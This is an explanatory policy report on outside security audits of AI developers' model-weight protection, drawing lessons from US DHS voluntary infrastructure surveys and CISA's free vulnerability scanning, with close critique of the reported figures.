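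How often something is checked would depend on how quickly it changes. Brundage and colleagues class a company's general security as slow to change, so an auditor might examine it once or twice a year. A training run, a release or a security incident would prompt an extra review, and software would monitor settings that can change at any moment. Deciding which changes matter is difficult. Financial auditors have thresholds for how large an error must be before it affects their opinion, but nobody has agreed on an equivalent for AI. Findings will lapse almost as soon as auditors issue them if the threshold is too low, while too high a threshold will let a company keep advertising a result that no longer describes its defences.

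### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 cover

Most of the outside security work that AI companies advertise follows general standards that long predate concern about model weights. For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines how a service company protects the systems and data its customers rely on. In a Type 1 report, the firm assesses whether the controls are well designed at a given date, and in a Type 2 report, it tests whether they worked over a period of months. According to The State of AI, a website about the industry, the report gives the scope, the period, the procedures and any exceptions the auditor found.

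ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company identifies its risks, chooses controls to deal with them and keeps both under review. A certification body approved by a national accreditation body checks that the company does this. Related standards cover cloud services (27017), personal data in public clouds (27018) and privacy (27701).

A company can get a clean SOC 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate without an auditor examining the place where it keeps its most valuable weights. The company decides which services and sites are in scope, and may leave out its research systems. Brundage and colleagues describe a company with a well-protected public service and much weaker protection for its training computers and stored weights. A thief could steal those weights without breaching the public service.

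Even within the scope, these standards do not specify which attackers the defences must stop. A company that promises to review access to a sensitive file every quarter could pass by carrying out the reviews, even if hundreds of people can read the file. Neither standard requires a limit on how fast data can leave the servers, one of the few measures aimed specifically at the theft of very large files. Two companies with the same certificate could therefore be at quite different Security Levels.

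The certificates still have some value for protecting weights. Auditors may check whether a company closes former employees' accounts, whether administrators log in securely and whether anyone reads security alerts. Criminals exploit such failures, and a company that cannot pass an ordinary audit is unlikely to reach SL3.

### What OpenAI has had checked

OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists eight enterprise products, including ChatGPT Business and ChatGPT Enterprise, and shows which of them fall within the company's SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 27701 programmes. Because the list covers only products, it does not show whether an auditor examined the servers that hold models OpenAI has trained but not released.

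OpenAI says on its trust portal that an independent auditor, whom it does not name there, assessed its controls for security, confidentiality, privacy and availability. It also claims certification to ISO 27001, 27017, 27018 and 27701. Customers can request the SOC 2 report, which contains the auditor's account of the scope and any exceptions. Anyone without the report has to rely on OpenAI's statement that the audit took place and went well.

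According to an unofficial copy of OpenAI's security page, outside firms also regularly carry out penetration tests on its API and the business versions of ChatGPT. This is the company's own statement, and it refers to the products that customers use. OpenAI's bug bounty programme invites outsiders to report security flaws and offers legal protection for good-faith research, but it does not produce an overall verdict on the company's security.

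The outside work that OpenAI describes in most detail, in *Strengthening safety with external testing*, takes three forms: independent evaluations of what models can do, reviews of how OpenAI measures risk, and sessions in which specialists try a model on tasks from their own field. All three concern the model and OpenAI's assessment of it, so none is a security audit, even when the topic is cybersecurity.

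In its filing for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a scheme under which AI companies report on their own practices, OpenAI describes its general risk management principles as "aligned with ISO 27001 and NIST", but a company can align its practices with a standard without any outsider checking them. An older OpenAI post, *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, lists audit and compliance programmes designed for AI among six measures that would need research and investment, so OpenAI recognised that the general certificates left a gap.

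### What Anthropic has claimed and what outsiders could check

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a new set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* says all its earlier models had run under a lower baseline. The accompanying report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), says the new measures protect model weights against attackers other than states. They include limits on how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems, control over what software staff computers can run, and a rule that two people must authorise certain actions. ASL-3 is a level on Anthropic's own scale and is not the same as RAND's SL3, though both address organised cybercrime.

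The ASL-3 security standard also calls for outside scrutiny through independent validation of the company's threat assessment, an audit of a sample of controls to see whether they work, and periodic attacks by expert testers. Such an audit would be much better evidence of protection against weight theft than a SOC 2 report, because the sampled controls are meant to protect the weights, though a sample could still miss an open route to them. But the standard only states what Anthropic expects to do. To judge whether it has done so, an outsider would also need to know who did the checking, what they had access to and what they found.

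In *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on LessWrong, an outside writer questions whether Anthropic meets the security standard in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Part of the argument in the comments is about whether a cloud company that hosts Anthropic's models might try to steal from Anthropic. Someone replying from Anthropic's side says that this threat is outside the policy's scope. The critic disagrees and quotes the policy's promise of protection against "most attackers", with a list that includes organised cybercrime groups. An auditor would have to settle whether the policy covers this threat before testing anything, since the same defences could pass under one reading and fail under the other.

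Anthropic adopted the protections as a precaution before deciding whether Claude Opus 4 needed them, and said it might turn them off if it found that a model did not. An audit finding from that period would need an expiry condition of the kind Brundage and colleagues propose, because Anthropic could, without breaking its own policy, remove the controls the auditor had tested.

In the February 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic promised to publish Risk Reports with some details removed, and said it aims to have credible outside parties review them. The reports cover the risks of its models and the measures against them, so a reviewer with full access could examine the claims about weights. The August 2026 report, which includes the admission about insiders and government-backed hackers, is still Anthropic's own account, but it is easier to believe than a favourable one because the company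 had little to gain by understating its security.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI

Brundage and colleagues found that Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessment but does not name the assessors. They describe Meta, Mistral and xAI as less consistent than OpenAI and Anthropic in using outside assessors. These remarks are mainly about tests of models, so they do not show whether the four companies have had security audits. Any of them may hold general certificates or commission penetration tests. Guarding weights matters less for some Meta, Mistral and xAI models, because the companies have released those models' weights for anyone to download.

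Brundage and colleagues judged that, across the industry, ordinary security auditing is mature and widely used, but outside assessment of how weights are protected is "far less developed". They also note that outside assessors mostly measure how AI systems behave and seldom verify a company's specific claims, partly because claims about how well safeguards work are often vague.

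## Voluntary security surveys of US critical infrastructure, 2009 to 2011

Little is public about how AI companies respond to outside security reviews, but much more is known about other private operators. In fiscal years 2009 to 2011, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) carried out about 2,800 free, confidential security reviews at sites such as dams, water works, power plants and commercial buildings. The main evidence on these reviews comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Its report *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2012) covers which operators accepted a review, why others refused, how quickly operators received the results and what they did in response.

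Critical infrastructure means assets whose loss would seriously harm the country's security, economy or public health. Private firms own most of it, and DHS has little power to regulate most of those firms. It could offer a security review, but the operator could refuse it or ignore the result. The reviews dealt largely with fences, guards and gates, so they reveal little about how to stop someone copying a file, but they do show how private firms react when a government offers to look for their weaknesses.

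GAO compared DHS's databases and sent a questionnaire to the 83 DHS field advisers who had at least a year in the job, 80 of whom replied. It also interviewed the operators of 10 high-priority sites in New Jersey, Virginia and California. It did not choose these sites at random, so the operators' views may not be typical.

### What operators received

The security survey, the shorter of the two reviews, took between half a day and a full day. DHS launched it in September 2007 and gave the work to its field advisers, who held 88 posts around the country by July 2011. If an operator agreed, the adviser and the operator's staff worked through more than 1,500 variables in six areas, including physical security, the guard force and the site's dependence on outside services. The adviser sent the answers to Argonne National Laboratory, a federal research centre, which turned them into scores from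 0 (low protection) to 100 (high protection).

The adviser later brought the operator a dashboard, an interactive chart that compared the site's scores with the lowest, average and highest scores of similar sites. The table shows some figures from an example GAO printed.

| Area | This site | Sector minimum | Sector average | Sector maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 44 | 15 | 44 | 70 |
| Physical security | 38 | 2 | 30 | 52 |
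| Guard force | 48 | 2 | 70 | 90 |
| Security management | 60 | 40 | 70 | 85 |
| Information sharing | 44 | 20 | 50 | 75 |

The dashboard contained no recommendations, but the operator could change an answer, for instance by adding a fence, and see how the score changed. In this example, the guard force scored 22 points below the average, which would help a security manager who has to ask for money. The physical security score is easier to misread because it is above average, but the best site in the sector scored only 52 out of 100. An above-average score shows how the site compares with others but doesn't show which attackers it could stop.

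The average came only from sites whose operators had agreed to a survey, and those sites may have differed from the rest. DHS also sent sector-wide summaries of the scores to the federal agencies responsible for each sector. Officials at three of the four agencies that GAO interviewed objected to the method, which grouped sites regardless of size or importance. An official at the fourth doubted that DHS had surveyed enough sites to describe the sector.

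A survey this short could not test much. If an adviser covered all 1,500 variables in an eight-hour day, each would get about 19 seconds. Advisers could skip some questions depending on earlier answers, but they still had to rely heavily on what the operator's staff said. The survey had no pass mark, and nobody could have used its score as an audit conclusion.

Operators still seem to have liked the comparison. About 95 percent of the advisers called it a great or moderate incentive to take part, and one operator told GAO that it made the dashboard extremely valuable. The comparison suits a sector with hundreds of similar sites, because with only a few rivals the minimum and maximum could reveal a competitor's score.

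DHS's longer review, the vulnerability assessment, took up to three days and ended in a written report with suggestions. The core team consisted of two members of the National Guard, a physical security planner and a systems analyst, and other specialists could join them. One report suggested that the operator consider more cameras, barriers to stop vehicles entering at speed, and better guard training. Before 2010 the assessments followed no consistent method, so DHS could not compare sites. DHS then rewrote the assessments to include about three-quarters of the survey's questions, and from 2011 they could also produce a dashboard.

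### How many operators took part

GAO counted 2,195 surveys and 655 vulnerability assessments that DHS completed in the three years. DHS had told its advisers to start with a yearly list of high-priority sites. The top sites on the list were those whose loss could do damage on the scale of Hurricane Katrina or the attacks of 11 September 2001. GAO and DHS disagreed widely about how many of the reviews were at listed sites.

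| | GAO's count | DHS's count |
|---|---|---|
| All surveys | 2,195 | 2,128 |
| Surveys at high-priority sites | 241 (11.0%) | 674 (31.6%) |
| All assessments | 655 | 652 |
| Assessments at high-priority sites | 67 (10.2%) | 173 (26.5%) |

The gap arose because DHS kept its list of important sites and its record of reviews in separate databases with no shared ID number. GAO used software to compare names and addresses, but entries for the same site often differed. A firm might be listed as "ABC Company" in one database and "ABC" in the other, or its address might be "Main Street" in one and "E. Main St." in the other. Only 135 surveys matched exactly, and GAO added 106 likely matches to reach 241. DHS staff went through more than 10,000 records by hand, using their own knowledge of the sites.

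DHS's figure is probably closer to the truth, because someone who knows a refinery can match records that list it under two names, which a computer program may miss. But the figure still depends on the judgement of officials who had an interest in a high count. By either figure, DHS fell well short of its goal of carrying out half of its reviews at high-priority sites. A senior DHS official described this unwritten goal to GAO in July 2011.

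Both percentages show only how DHS divided its effort between high-priority and less important sites, not what share of high-priority sites took part. If DHS had surveyed every high-priority site in the country and a great many others, the percentage could still have been low.

The number of outreach visits in GAO's report allows a rough estimate of uptake. Advisers made 2,946 visits in the same three years, including 1,050 to high-priority sites. DHS's count of surveys works out to 64 per 100 visits to high-priority sites and 77 per 100 visits to other sites. Operators of high-priority sites may therefore have been harder to persuade. But advisers may have visited those sites more than once, which would lower their ratio, and neither ratio includes operators who refused even a visit. Just over half of the advisers thought high-priority sites were as likely as others to accept a survey, while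 22 percent thought them more likely and 24 percent less likely.

DHS officials were reluctant to press operators for fear of damaging the relationship. They also pointed out that other federal bodies already regulated some of the most important sites, and that the department had shifted its attention to whole regions. These are reasonable explanations for a low figure, but DHS could not easily test them without reliable records. Its plans for 2012 set goals for the total number of reviews but not for reviews of high-priority sites. An agency can meet such goals by visiting the most willing operators, who may not include those who most need a review.

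### Why operators refused

DHS had almost no information about refusals. In November 2011 it gave GAO a list of 69 operators who had turned down a survey since March 2009. DHS guidelines issued in February 2011 told advisers to record the reason for each refusal, but the tool they used had no place to enter it.

The figure of 69 refusals is also too low to believe. With 2,195 completed surveys, it would mean that about 97 percent of operators who gave an answer agreed to a survey. Yet there were roughly 750 more outreach visits than surveys. Some of the extra visits may have been repeat visits or first meetings with operators who had not decided, but DHS officials admitted that advisers did not report refusals consistently.

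GAO therefore asked the advisers how often they had heard each of several reasons. The table shows the percentage who answered "often" or "sometimes".

| Reason given for refusing | Security survey | Vulnerability assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Already subject to federal or state regulation or inspection | 53% | 45% |
| Unwilling to sign the information protection form because of legal concerns about the data | 53% | 43% |
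| Known security gaps could make the owner liable after an incident | 44% | 41% |
| Company policy | 43% | 38% |
| No time or resources | 35% | 41% |
| A private firm had already assessed the site | 33% | 31% |
| Little sense of threat | 32% | 22% |
| Security programme not yet mature enough | 9% | 9% |

These are percentages of advisers, so they do not show how many operators had each concern. An adviser who heard a reason "sometimes" may have heard it from three sites. The answers are also second-hand, and operators may not have given the advisers their real reasons. Few operators would tell a government official that their security was too weak to show, which could be why that reason comes last.

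Fears about what might happen to the information came up more often as an obstacle to surveys than lack of time or a low sense of threat. DHS could have made the survey shorter if the main obstacle had been effort. But an operator who worries about leaks or lawsuits has more to fear from a thorough survey than from a superficial one, so better reviews could make this problem worse.

Refusals because a site is already regulated are less worrying if the other inspection checks the same things. A local adviser can do little about a refusal based on company policy, because head office makes that decision. About 39 percent of the advisers thought that senior leaders, including those at DHS, could do more to promote the surveys in meetings with industry. Of the 12 trade associations GAO contacted, 10 knew about the reviews, but only six knew whether any of their members had taken part.

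The advisers also rated what might persuade an operator to accept a survey. The fact that it was a free government service ranked near the top, with 94 percent calling it a great or moderate incentive. Only 38 percent said the same of an appeal to patriotic duty. The advisers were judging their own programme, but their ratings suggest that an agency should expect operators to ask what they will get from a review.

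### Legal protection for what operators disclosed

When an operator accepts a security review, someone else holds a record of its weaknesses. Members of the public can request documents from US federal agencies under the Freedom of Information Act, and an operator might reasonably fear that a competitor, a journalist or an attacker would request that record. Congress passed the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 to encourage operators to share information voluntarily despite this fear. DHS then set up a programme that limits public disclosure of this information under the Freedom of Information Act and other laws, and is meant to keep it safe.

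The rules for protecting operators' information took years to settle. GAO's *Information Sharing* (2006) said that assuring operators DHS would protect their information was among the challenges the programme still faced. It recommended a deadline for the final rule so that operators would know what protection to expect, and DHS issued the rule in September 2006. The rule allowed DHS to protect whole categories of information automatically, which gave operators more certainty, and allowed other federal agencies to collect information on DHS's behalf.

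DHS also made it easier for approved state and local governments to share the protected information with one another. GAO had recommended incentives to draw more users into the programme, and DHS accredited Maryland, Arizona, California and Massachusetts to receive the material. This made the information more useful to emergency planners but also let more people read it, which may have increased the concerns of operators already worried about where their data would go.

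The law did not remove operators' fears. In late 2011, nine years after Congress passed it, over half of the advisers still heard operators refuse a survey because they would not sign the form that brought their information under the law's protection. Twenty percent of advisers heard this reason "often", a higher share than for any other reason.

They had some grounds for doubt. In June 2011, DHS's inspector general examined the database that held the protected information. According to GAO, the inspector general found no high-risk security weaknesses but warned that insufficient training and other system vulnerabilities might put the information at risk. The inspector general also recommended that DHS track who had access and periodically check whether they still needed it. DHS began to track training but did not say whether it would introduce the periodic checks.

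Fear of liability is harder for a law like this to address. Suppose a survey shows that a side gate does not lock, the operator does nothing, and an intruder later uses the gate to cause an explosion. The victims could argue that the operator knew of the danger. Even if the law completely barred the use of the government's copy of the survey in court, the operator's managers would still have known about the gate, and a lawyer might be able to prove it from internal emails or a rejected request for a new lock. An operator that never had the survey could say it had not known. The risk is greatest for operators that expect findings they cannot afford to act on.

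A disclosure law also does nothing to stop a thief. It binds the officials who hold the record, while an intruder can ignore it.

### Late results

Operators who agreed to a survey often received the results late. DHS's guidelines gave advisers 30 days to deliver a survey dashboard. GAO found that 139 (24 percent) of the 570 dashboards due in fiscal year 2011 arrived on time and 344 (60 percent) arrived late. Nearly half of the late ones took more than twice the time allowed. DHS had no usable delivery date for most of the rest.

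The record for vulnerability assessments was worse, although managers expected those reports within 60 days, twice as long as for surveys. DHS delivered only 26 of 206 reports (13 percent) on time and 84 percent late. Just over half of all reports were more than 60 days overdue. At one site that GAO visited, the operator was still waiting for its assessment report after seven months. At another, 10 months had passed since the survey, and the site's representative did not know that a dashboard was supposed to follow.

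DHS gave several reasons for the recorded delays. A change in its quality checks had created a backlog of assessment reports, and an adviser had to meet the operator in person to hand over and explain the results. Some advisers may also have delivered results on time but recorded the date late. DHS could not estimate how often that happened, so the true figures may be somewhat better.

When a security review's report is delayed by several months, the weaknesses it identifies remain unfixed in the meantime, and the operator may conclude that they were not urgent. The delay also damages trust, which a voluntary programme needs. One adviser told GAO that late reports had created a serious credibility problem with local operators.

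DHS later fixed this problem more clearly than the others. According to the web page for GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2012), DHS began delivering results over the internet in February 2013. Overdue results fell from 258 in July 2012 to 22 in September 2013 and to zero a year later. Part of the improvement may come from a new way of counting, because DHS had told GAO that it would treat a dashboard as delivered once it was on the website. Operators no longer had to wait for a meeting, but a dashboard could count as delivered even if nobody had explained it or opened it.

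### What operators did with the findings

In January 2011, DHS advisers began using a revised questionnaire to ask operators what they had changed since their survey. By the end of September, they had followed up with 610 sites. GAO reports that 126 of these sites (21 percent) had completed at least one security improvement. Operators at 102 sites, about 17 percent of the 610, said they had done so because of the survey.

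Improvements were planned or under way at 250 sites, or 41 percent. DHS did not record whether the survey had prompted these, so they cannot be added to the 102 attributed to it. At least 234 sites, or 38 percent, reported no improvements completed, under way or planned, and the number is higher if any of the 250 had also completed improvements.

The figures do not support the conclusion that the survey caused about one operator in six to improve its security.

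Operators gave these answers themselves to a DHS adviser, often one with whom they hoped to stay on good terms. They could easily give the survey some of the credit for an improvement they had already decided to make, such as building a fence. GAO's account does not describe any independent check that the improvements existed or made the sites safer. The most common improvements were to physical security and information sharing, and the latter could mean no more than joining a working group.

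DHS also did not collect data on similar sites that had no survey, so it could not tell how many of the improvements would have happened anyway. If, hypothetically, 15 percent of those sites had completed an improvement over the same period, the surveys would account for only about 6 of the 21 percentage points. Operators who refused a survey would not have made a good comparison group, since they may have cared less about security or already had a regulator checking it.

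DHS could have obtained better evidence at little cost. Its advisers could not visit every willing site at once, so DHS could have randomized the order of visits and compared surveyed sites with those still waiting. It could also have repeated the survey a year later to see whether scores had risen.

Follow-up was also uneven. Advisers were supposed to contact operators 180 days after a survey, but GAO found that they had reached only 208 (40 percent) of the 522 sites due for follow-up between January and September 2011. The other 402 of the 610 sites had received their surveys more than 180 days before the new questionnaire existed. These sites, two-thirds of the total, therefore had longer than the intended six months to make changes, so the 21 percent figure does not measure the share that improved within 180 days.

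The missing sites make the true share very uncertain. If we assume that the 208 sites credited the survey at the same rate as the whole group, about 35 of them made an improvement because of it. The share among all 522 sites could then be anywhere from 7 percent, if none of the 314 missing sites had made such an improvement, to 67 percent, if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but operators who had done nothing may have been harder to reach. DHS officials said they knew of no operator who had refused to answer, which suggests that many of the gaps came from scheduling.

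The 180-day limit may make the survey look less effective than it was. Six of the 10 site representatives GAO interviewed said six months would capture only the most basic improvements, because larger ones need planning and a budget. The other four did not comment. Some of the 250 sites with work planned or under way may have been responding to the survey but had not yet finished.

Some direct evidence suggests that operators found the results useful. Of the eight sites GAO visited that had received a dashboard or report, six had used it to support proposals for security improvements. One site representative said that management counted security among its top priorities until it was time to set the budget. These accounts suggest that an outside review can help modestly, by strengthening a security manager's case inside the company.

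The advisers were more enthusiastic, and 89 percent of them called the survey dashboard moderately or very useful for reducing risk. When DHS asked 79 federal officials responsible for the sectors how effective the surveys were, 53 percent did not know and 29 percent said good or excellent. The advisers knew the programme better than these officials, but running it may have biased their answers.

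DHS did not ask operators why they had left a weakness unrepaired. Officials told GAO that too many questions might harm their relationship with operators, which mattered more than the extra information. The same concern had made them cautious about promoting the surveys and asking why operators refused them. A voluntary programme depends on goodwill, but to protect it DHS gave up learning whether its reviews worked.

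### What changed after GAO's report

GAO made seven recommendations in 2012. DHS accepted all of them, and GAO eventually closed them as implemented. DHS gave each site an identification number so that its databases would match, and it set goals for reviews at high-priority sites. It also began to record why operators refused, in June 2013 according to GAO's web page, or in October 2013 according to *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Currie 2016), a GAO director's statement to Congress. In November 2014 DHS showed GAO a sample of the recorded reasons, but GAO's summary does not repeat them, so the advisers' recollections from 2011 remain the best public evidence of why operators refused.

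DHS also analysed its follow-up data for 2012. According to GAO, about 26 percent of operators who had received a survey reported a completed improvement, compared with 23 percent of those who had received a vulnerability assessment. This is surprising, because the assessment was longer, came with specific suggestions and gave the operator a year before the follow-up instead of six months. It might mean that recommendations make little difference to whether an operator acts, but different operators chose the two reviews, the assessments may have called for larger projects, and DHS delivered many of the reports late. DHS kept both follow-up periods. From June 2013 it also asked operators about planned improvements they attributed to its reviews and why they had or had not acted.

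A second GAO report, *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2014), found that the surveys were part of a much larger and poorly coordinated set of reviews. It counted more than 5,300 assessments by DHS offices in fiscal years 2011 to 2013. Over the same period, federal rules required as many as 7,600 operators to assess themselves. GAO compared 10 of the assessment methods and found large differences. The survey form was 296 pages long, while a form for railway bridges had 17 questions on a single page. All 10 methods covered perimeter security, but four left out cybersecurity.

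Field staff from three parts of DHS described "federal fatigue", or weariness with repeated requests, among operators whom several agencies had approached. An official from an industry association told GAO that the requests had gone beyond what was useful. Currie warned that this fatigue could reduce participation in the voluntary reviews. The evidence comes from a small number of interviews and does not show how many operators refused for this reason. GAO could not determine how often different offices had reviewed the same site, again because DHS's records did not match well enough.

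Attempts to avoid duplicate reviews could leave gaps in coverage. After new security rules for chemical plants took effect in 2007, the DHS office that enforced them asked for voluntary reviews to stop at the plants it regulated, and the survey programme cut back its work in the sector. But the number of regulated plants changes as firms alter the chemicals they handle. A former official from the enforcement office told GAO that, unless the two offices communicated constantly, some plants might receive neither kind of review. Currie repeated the point in 2016.

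DHS later simplified its services by merging the vulnerability assessment into the survey. DHS's *Critical Infrastructure Vulnerability Assessments* lists the survey among the department's voluntary reviews but no longer mentions the separate assessment. By July 2016, DHS offices had also agreed on a standard way to record a site's name, location and contact details, and they later gained access to a shared system showing which sites had already been reviewed.

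GAO closed five of the six recommendations in the 2014 report as implemented. The sixth called for guidance on what every federal vulnerability assessment should cover. DHS first objected that it could not make other departments follow its guidance, then set up a working group to write it. The group had produced a draft paper by June 2020, but GAO was unsure when or how DHS would finish the work and closed the recommendation as not implemented.

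## Free vulnerability scanning by the US cyber agency, 2022 to 2024

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress created within DHS in 2018, also offers free, voluntary vulnerability scanning. It examines an operator's systems over the internet, from the same position as an outside attacker, and sends the operator a list of the weaknesses it finds. Unlike the site surveys, which required DHS to send an adviser and the operator to let the adviser in, the scans need no visit. By August 2024, CISA had enrolled thousands of organisations in the service.

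### How the service works

An operator requests the service by email, signs forms and lists its internet-facing systems. According to CISA's *Cyber Assessment Fact Sheet Vulnerability Scanning* (2022), CISA then confirms a schedule and notifies the operator before the first scan. The scanner identifies which listed addresses have a working system behind them, then checks those systems for known software flaws and configuration errors without trying to break in.

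CISA rescans a system 12 hours after finding a critical flaw, 24 hours after a high-severity one, four days after a medium one and six days after a low one. It rescans systems with no known flaws after a week. If no device responds at an address, CISA waits at least 90 days before trying again, according to a guide for enrolled bodies from OCS, a Puerto Rico government office. A new server at a previously empty address could run for three months before CISA notices it.

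The operator gets a weekly report with recommended fixes, and CISA's *Cyber Hygiene Services* lists separate alerts for urgent findings. CISA's *Free Cybersecurity Services and Tools* describes the process as mostly automated. Scanning starts within 72 hours of the paperwork, and the first report follows within two weeks. By contrast, a DHS site survey took up to a day of the operator's time, and the results often arrived months late.

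Scanning also requires less trust than a site visit. Operators who share sensitive information with CISA's services get the same legal protection against disclosure that DHS offered with its surveys, according to the agency's services catalogue (CISA, 2022). They also have less to disclose, since anyone on the internet could run similar checks. But operators still fear liability, because a weekly report is written proof that they knew about a flaw.

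### The January 2025 study

CISA (2025) published its *Cybersecurity Performance Goals Adoption Report* on 10 January 2025. The goals are voluntary security practices that CISA first issued in October 2022. To measure their adoption, the agency analysed scans of 7,791 critical infrastructure organisations enrolled between August 2022 and August 2024. It found the largest effects in healthcare, water, communications and government.

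CISA found progress on six of the goals, including repairing known flaws and removing risky services from the internet. The average number of known exploited vulnerabilities (flaws that attackers have already used somewhere) continued to fall. According to Cybersecurity Dive, repair times and the number of tickets for these flaws dropped by 50 percent for critical flaws and 25 percent for high-severity ones. The article may have merged separate findings, since two different measures are unlikely to have fallen by the same amounts.

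Some press coverage, including Smith (2025), in *New CISA Report Reveals Improved Cybersecurity Across CI Sector*, repeated a claim that enrolment had increased by 201 percent. It rose from 3,874 organisations to 7,791. The final number is 201 percent of the first, but the increase is

(7,791 − 3,874) / 3,874 ≈ 1.01

or about 101 percent. Cybersecurity Dive came much closer when it reported that enrolment had nearly doubled, though on these figures it slightly more than doubled. Even the starting number is uncertain, because an earlier CISA analysis gave 4,297 organisations for August 2022, which would make the increase about 81 percent. The two counts may have covered different kinds of organisation. Neither gives the uptake, because neither includes the operators who did not enrol.

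That earlier analysis, in Radesky, Beach and Colombo's *Cybersecurity Performance Goals*, gives more detail on the flaws. It followed nearly 3,500 organisations that had enrolled before April 2022. The table compares known exploited vulnerabilities in April 2022 and June 2023, and exposed services in the seven months before and the eight months after CISA published the goals.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
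|---|---|---|
| Known exploited vulnerabilities per organisation | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Organisations exposing FTP (file transfer) | 20.0% | 18.8% |
| Organisations exposing RDP (remote control of a Windows computer) | 9.3% | 9.2% |
| Organisations exposing Telnet (an old form of remote login) | 7.7% | 7.2% |
| Organisations exposing SMB (file sharing) | 6.1% | 6.5% |

Known exploited vulnerabilities fell by almost half, while exposed services barely changed overall and one type of service became more common. Operators may have found it easier to install an update than to close a service that their staff or suppliers used every day. Alternatively, something other than the scans may have led them to install updates. The weekly reports covered both kinds of weakness, so if they were the main cause, exposed services might have fallen more clearly too.

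### Did the scans cause the improvement?

CISA's figures are much better evidence that something changed than the follow-up data from the site surveys. In the surveys, operators told an adviser what they had improved, while CISA could check for itself whether a flaw was still there. The check isn't foolproof, because a flaw also disappears from the results if the operator blocks the scanner or takes the system off the list of systems to scan.

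The cause of the change is harder to establish because every organisation in the study had chosen to enrol. An operator that signs up for weekly reports of its flaws probably has someone who intends to fix them, and might have fixed many without the reports. Radesky and colleagues found that new enrollees reduced their exposure by an average of 20 percent within three months. The timing suggests that the reports helped, but some of these operators may have enrolled because they had just hired a security manager or received a budget for repairs.

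Other pressures to install updates were growing at the same time. In November 2021 CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to fix known exploited vulnerabilities by set deadlines, according to TechRadar's *10 emergency directives retired as CISA declares them redundant*. Federal agencies can enrol in the scanning service, and government was among the sectors that improved most. CISA also ran a publicity campaign, Shields Up, and in 2023 it sent more than 1,700 warnings about flaws used in ransomware attacks, according to Industrial Cyber's *CISA’s 2023 Year in Review highlights efforts to safeguard critical infrastructure*. Those warnings drew on the scanning programme, so they were partly a result of it.

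The goals themselves may have had some influence. Known exploited vulnerabilities were already falling by about 0.015 per organisation per month before CISA published the goals, and afterwards they fell by about 0.024 a month. But an operator that had never heard of the goals could also reduce its vulnerabilities by installing updates, so the decline does not show that operators had adopted the goals.

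The group measured in the 2025 study doubled in size, so if CISA averaged over whoever was enrolled at the time, some of the reported decline could also come from new members. For example, if 4,000 organisations average 0.5 serious flaws each and 4,000 smaller ones join with an average of 0.1, the overall average falls to 0.3, a drop of 40 percent, even though nobody has repaired anything. The earlier analysis avoids this problem by following organisations that were already enrolled.

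CISA also advertises that organisations typically reduce their risk by 40 percent in their first year of scanning. The page making this claim gives no source or method, and counting flaws does not measure the risk of a break-in.

A randomised trial could settle most of this. About 1,800 organisations joined in the year to June 2023, which would have been plenty for a trial. CISA could scan every new applicant from the first day, but send weekly reports to a randomly chosen half immediately and to the other half after three months. It would still have to warn both groups about flaws that criminals were exploiting, so the trial would measure only how the reports affected less urgent weaknesses.

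That design covers only operators who apply. To learn about the rest, CISA could send invitations to a random half of, say, all water utilities, and use public data on exposed systems to count the flaws in both halves. The effect of the service on the utilities that enrolled because of the invitation would be

(average flaws if invited − average flaws if not invited) / (share enrolled if invited − share enrolled if not invited)

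If, for example, 25 percent of invited utilities and 5 percent of the others enrolled, and the two groups averaged 0.45 and 0.50 flaws per utility, the service would have removed an average of 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25 flaws from each utility that enrolled because it was invited. The calculation assumes that an invitation has no effect on a utility that ignores it. The trial would also measure how many utilities accept an invitation, which the enrolment totals do not show.

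### A deeper test for a few operators

CISA also carries out penetration tests, which it calls Risk and Vulnerability Assessments. In fiscal year 2023, CISA and the Coast Guard together completed 143 of them, according to CISA (2024). The scanning service covered nearly 7,000 organisations that year, about 50 for every penetration test. CISA reserved its tests for federal agencies, high-priority infrastructure operators and selected state and local bodies, while the Coast Guard tested maritime operators.

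In these tests, a team works remotely and on site to find the easiest way in, then tries to move through the network without disrupting it. The operator gets a report that describes the testers' route and recommends fixes.

The testers mostly succeeded with ordinary methods. In 41 percent of their successful attempts to get into a network, they used a valid account, meaning a real login that they had stolen or guessed, or that had belonged to a former employee. Phishing, or tricking staff with a deceptive message, was the second most common method. In 89 percent of the Coast Guard's assessments, testers gained control of an administrator's account by cracking stored passwords. Many organisations in different sectors had the same weaknesses.

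The 41 percent is a share of successful attempts, so we cannot use it to work out what proportion of the organisations the testers got into. The results still show a serious limit of scanning. A check for known software flaws will not detect that an employee has reused a password or would click on a convincing link. An operator could therefore receive a weekly report that lists no flaws and still be vulnerable to the methods that worked best for the testers.

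### What a scan would miss at an AI developer

If an AI developer enrolled, the scanner might find an unpatched remote-access server or a test machine left open to the internet. These findings would be useful because criminals look for the same weaknesses. But CISA scans only static public IP addresses, and a well-run developer would not keep its weights on a machine reachable from the internet.

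The scan would therefore reveal almost nothing about internal access to the weights. It could not show whether 40 or 400 people can copy them, or whether moving a very large file sets off an alarm. An employee who copies the weights with a valid login leaves no trace visible from outside the network. Most of the SL3 controls discussed earlier concern activity inside the network.

The scan also leaves out suppliers' systems, unless the developer lists them and has the right to do so. The intruders who reached Fireworks AI's development machines in October 2026 came in through a cloud provider, so a scan of Fireworks' own addresses might have found nothing wrong.

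A scanner also detects only flaws that are already catalogued. Scanning is a reasonable test of defences against criminals who rely on old flaws, but the most capable states can find new ones. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that a developer is secure against those states.

### What CISA can still offer in 2026

Vulnerability scanning has so far survived the cuts to CISA better than the agency's more labor-intensive services. WaterISAC's *CISA Releases Vulnerability Scanning Testimonial Fact Sheet* (2026) shows that CISA was still promoting the scanning to water utilities in early 2026. The service is mostly automated, so CISA needs few extra staff to add another operator.

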